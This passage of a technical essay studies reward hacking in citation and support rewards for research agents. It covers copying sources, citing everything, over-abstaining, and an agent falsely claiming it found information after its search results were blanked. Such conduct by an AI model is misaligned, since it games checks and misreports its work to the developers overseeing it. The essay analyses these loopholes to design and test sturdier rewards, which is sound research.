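| Is on another topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The format score is 1, the maximum. Average recall is 0.375 and $\bar{F}$ is about 0.417, so the total reward is 0.6 × 0.417 + 0.4 = 0.65. If none of the four snippets supported anything, the answer would still earn 0.4 for citing identifiers that exist. Deleting the last two claims would raise the reward to 0.9. Deletion would improve the answer if the claims were false, but make it less useful if they were true and the agent had merely cited the wrong snippet.

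After reinforcement learning, citation precision on a set of scientific questions rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. A different AI model from the one used in training judged these answers, which makes the gains more convincing. It is unclear how much the citation reward contributed, because the main reward came from question-specific rubrics. Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after step 650, partly because it slowed training, and switched it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 after citations had got worse. When they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 both with and without the reward, average scores on four benchmarks were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without. The later decline in citations suggests that the reward may still matter in longer training.

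A support reward also depends on how its judge defines support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its judge's instructions define a claim as fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it, and describe the claim and snippet as "almost identical". Under that description, copying the snippet is the safest way to write a supported claim.

### When the model copies its sources

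Models do learn to copy retrieved text. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and retrieved passages, and rewarded them for the share of their sentences that a checker found supported. Before training, sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was an easy way to raise the score.

They also tried two common defences: a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour, and a direct penalty for copying. The table shows the results on one set of questions. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it based on the question alone. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

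| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals | Words per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 74 | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 14 | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 60 | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 37 | 20.2% |

With the support reward alone, almost every sentence was supported, but the answers shrank to about 14 words and were correct much less often. With the KL penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model refused to answer most questions. Each defence removed one way to score without writing useful, supported sentences, but training then led the model to another.

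Pham and colleagues' own method credits a sentence only if the model did not copy it, the question alone does not support it, and the passages do support it. The method also changes GRPO to compare each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers, instead of giving each whole answer one advantage. A sentence that fails any of the three tests ranks last.

They tested this with four models on five sets of questions. In the median case, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. Both figures come from checkers that were not used in training. Two AI judges that compared whole answers rated the new model's answers about equal overall to the original model's, and rated every other trained model lower.

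Light rewording is a likely next loophole. The copying test looks for runs of identical words, so a model could change a few words in each copied sentence and get credit for writing it. The two headline measures use the same definition of copying, so they would miss this too, but the judges of whole answers might notice.

Shao and colleagues address copying with a rubric that changes during training. A language model compares several of the agent's answers to a question and writes new criteria, including penalties for tricks it detects, such as copying text verbatim to increase citation precision. This can catch tricks that nobody predicted, but only if the model identifies them.

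### When the model cites everything it found

An agent can also raise its chance of citing the right source by citing every source. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents on questions that require combining several facts. One of their rewards was coverage, the share of the necessary facts that the cited passages contain. Suppose an agent's searches return 20 passages, and two of them together contain all the necessary facts. Citing all 20 gives the same full coverage as citing only those two.

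To separate these answers, an AI judge also rates how many of the citations are redundant or irrelevant. The penalty is 0 if there are none, 0.25 if they make up less than a quarter, 0.5 if they make up between a quarter and a half, and 1 above that. In the example, 18 of the 20 citations are irrelevant, so citing everything incurs the full penalty. The advantage used in training is

$$A = 2\,\hat{o} + 3\,\hat{c} - \hat{d}$$

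where $o$ is the reward for the final answer, $c$ the coverage and $d$ the redundancy penalty. The hats mean that each has been standardised within the group of answers, as in GRPO.

The penalty separates answers with equal coverage, but the weights still favour citing too much over missing a fact. Suppose half the answers in a group cite only one of the two necessary passages, the other half cite all 20, and all reach the same final answer. Standardised coverage and redundancy are both −1 for the first half and +1 for the second. Answers that cite everything get an advantage of 3 − 1 = +2, and the others get −2. The agent will learn to cite selectively only once it sometimes finds both passages and cites little else. Once more than half of the citations are irrelevant, adding more irrelevant ones does not increase the penalty.

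*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write and answer peer reviews, uses a simpler rule that penalises an agent when the ratio of citations to sources exceeds 3.5. The rule needs no judge, but an agent can stay under the limit with citations that support nothing.

### Rewarding reliance on the evidence

These rewards don't test citation faithfulness, since an agent can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem it calls tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns its reward with correctly formatted searches and correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the searches return.

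Ma and colleagues saw signs of this after retraining an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. Its rewards covered only format and correct answers. Web searches made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and only 3.2% opened web pages. This is only suggestive, because an agent could also rely on one tool because that tool usually works. In a more direct test, they replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". In the example they print, DeepResearcher's reasoning included a claim that it had found the information, and they report that this often happened in other cases.

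Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, requires the agent to begin each reasoning step after a search with a verdict on whether the results were helpful. If they were, it must also give the identifiers of the useful passages. A parser checks that the identifiers exist and agree with the verdict. The training software then alters the evidence and measures how the probability of a "yes" verdict changes. If $q$ is the probability with the real results and $q'$ the probability with the altered ones, the reward is

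$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the verdict was yes} \\ q' - q & \text{if the verdict was no} \end{cases}$$

If the agent answers "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic. If the agent's probability of "yes" then falls from 0.90 to 0.20, it earns 0.70. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the agent earns 0.05, because its verdict hardly depended on the passages. If the agent answers "no", the software replaces one result with an AI-written passage that seems relevant, and the agent earns more if its probability of "yes" rises.

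The full reward averages this score with the parser's score and a score for the final answer. Early in training, the answer score mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. It gives more weight to correctness as the agent gets more questions right.

The trained agent outscored the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven sets of general questions, by 4.2 to 10.6 points according to an AI judge and by 0.6 to 7.6 points on word overlap with the reference answer. It also did better with tools it had not seen in training. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

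Ma and colleagues also varied parts of the method. Altering the evidence at two steps per answer instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result. Without the reward for support, training often collapsed. Giving support and correctness equal weight, instead of shifting gradually from one to the other, slowed learning and lowered the final score. An agent that only imitated examples in the required format did much worse, so the format alone does not explain the gains.

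But these results mostly measure accuracy, which can improve without the agent relying more on its sources. The test that Wallat and colleagues proposed, which changes the relevant fact in a document, would be more direct. The reward depends only on whether the verdict changes, not on whether the final answer does. Since the replacement text is on another topic, an agent could earn the reward by recognising the topic and still answer from memory. The test after a "no" may even make the agent more gullible, because the inserted passage need not be true and an agent that correctly distrusted it would earn less.

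### How to test a check before training on it

Developers can find many of these loopholes before training a model. They need a few hundred of that model's outputs that people have already sorted into good and bad.

They can start by adding the marker to bad outputs and changing nothing else. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average score the check gives. The share of the reward that the marker can earn alone is

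$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{bad, marked}} - \bar{s}_{\text{bad}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{good}} - \bar{s}_{\text{bad}}}$$

DR Tulu's citation reward gives 0 to an answer that has no citations when every claim needs one. Adding one irrelevant citation with a valid identifier raises the score to 0.4, and a perfect answer scores 1, so $m$ is 40%. A developer could learn this in minutes, then either lower the weight of the format score or multiply the two scores instead of adding them.

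The opposite test removes the marker from good outputs. For example, a refusal can keep its explanation without the apology, and an answer can name its sources in the sentence instead of in brackets. If the score falls, the check is penalising good work for its appearance. Ordinary software should make these edits where possible, because a language model may also improve the content. The reformatting test that used GPT-4o had this problem.

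Good outputs may also score higher merely because they are longer or contain more citations. The developer should compare good and bad outputs with the same length and number of citations. If the good outputs no longer score higher, as happened with Naboulsi's citation scorer, the check was mostly measuring length or counting citations.

The test set should include questions that the available sources cannot answer. Saying so should score higher than inventing an answer on these questions, but lower than a correct answer on answerable ones. Goyal's reward would fail the second requirement for many answers, since citing nothing scores higher than citing one real work for every three invented ones. Even a small reward for abstaining can make a model abstain too often. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave 0.05 points for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer, a model that had no supervised training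 on search examples ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions.

To address this, they set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. They first estimated the probability $p$ that an ordinary trained agent would answer correctly, then used a starting reward of $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where a smaller $\gamma$ encourages the agent to try. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, the starting reward is about 0.21 points for a question with a 30% chance of success. The reward then falls if the agent abstains too often and rises if it abstains too rarely. For an agent first trained on supervised examples, this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy across all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

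Next, the developer can put the check under mild optimization pressure by sampling 16 answers to each question and keeping the one the check scores highest. If the check's score rises but another measure of quality does not, training will probably widen the gap between the two. This test takes far less compute than a training run, but it can only reveal tricks the model already uses occasionally.

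That other measure should share no features with the reward, unlike the legal study's Confidence Theater Score. A judge or jury from other companies can work, unless it shares the training judge's biases, but having people read the highest-scoring answers is better. The developer should also avoid using this measure to decide which version of the model to release, since choosing the version with the best score also optimizes for the measure. For this reason, Choi and colleagues used one set of passages to choose among 22 saved versions of their model and reported results on another.

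The measure remains useful once training starts. In one comparison by Shao and colleagues, a model that skipped supervised training reached the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks than one that had it. They suggest that exploiting the training judge may be one of several causes. Tests with known markers might not predict such a failure, because developers can only add or remove markers they have thought of.

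### What stricter checks cost

Support checks take a lot of computation in training because every answer can require dozens of judgements. Shao and colleagues scored 256 answers per step, and their finished agent wrote about 36 citations per answer on scientific questions. If each citation needs one call to the judge for recall and another for precision, a step takes about 18,000 calls. Their run took 70 days, and they couldn't speed it up with more computing power because of limits on how fast they could call outside services.

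A developer can reduce the computation needed by running the least demanding checks first and sending only references that exist to the judge. The developer can also check a random sample. Proof-of-Use alters the evidence at only one randomly chosen step per answer, and the agent cannot know in advance which one. Sampling makes the reward noisier but gives the model the same incentive on average. Goyal saved time by storing the results of earlier lookups and dropping a third index, which had not changed any verdict on a test set of 47 references.

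Stricter checks also penalise some honest answers. On those 47 references, Goyal's program accepted no false references but rejected about 7.7% of the real ones, or roughly three. The set contained at most about nine false references, so the true rate of wrong acceptances could be well above zero. Each rejected real reference adds −2 to the reward's numerator instead of +1. The mistakes mainly affected conference papers, works with short titles and papers available only as preprints, so a model could learn to avoid citing them.

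These errors matter more as the model improves. Suppose a checker rejects 8% of sound citations and 90% of bad ones. When 90 of every 100 citations are sound, it rejects about seven sound ones and nine bad ones. Once training raises the number of sound citations to 98, it rejects about eight sound ones and two bad ones. About 80% of the penalties then fall on sound citations, and further training mostly teaches the model to satisfy the checker.

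The other remedies have similar drawbacks. Choi and colleagues' reward marks a suitable paper wrong if the original author cited a different one. The redundancy penalty applies to a second source for the same fact, which ALCE does not penalize. Pham and colleagues' method gives no credit for quoting, even when the exact wording matters, as in a statute. Proof-of-Use gives no reward for citations or support to an agent that answers without searching, even if the question is easy and the answer is right.
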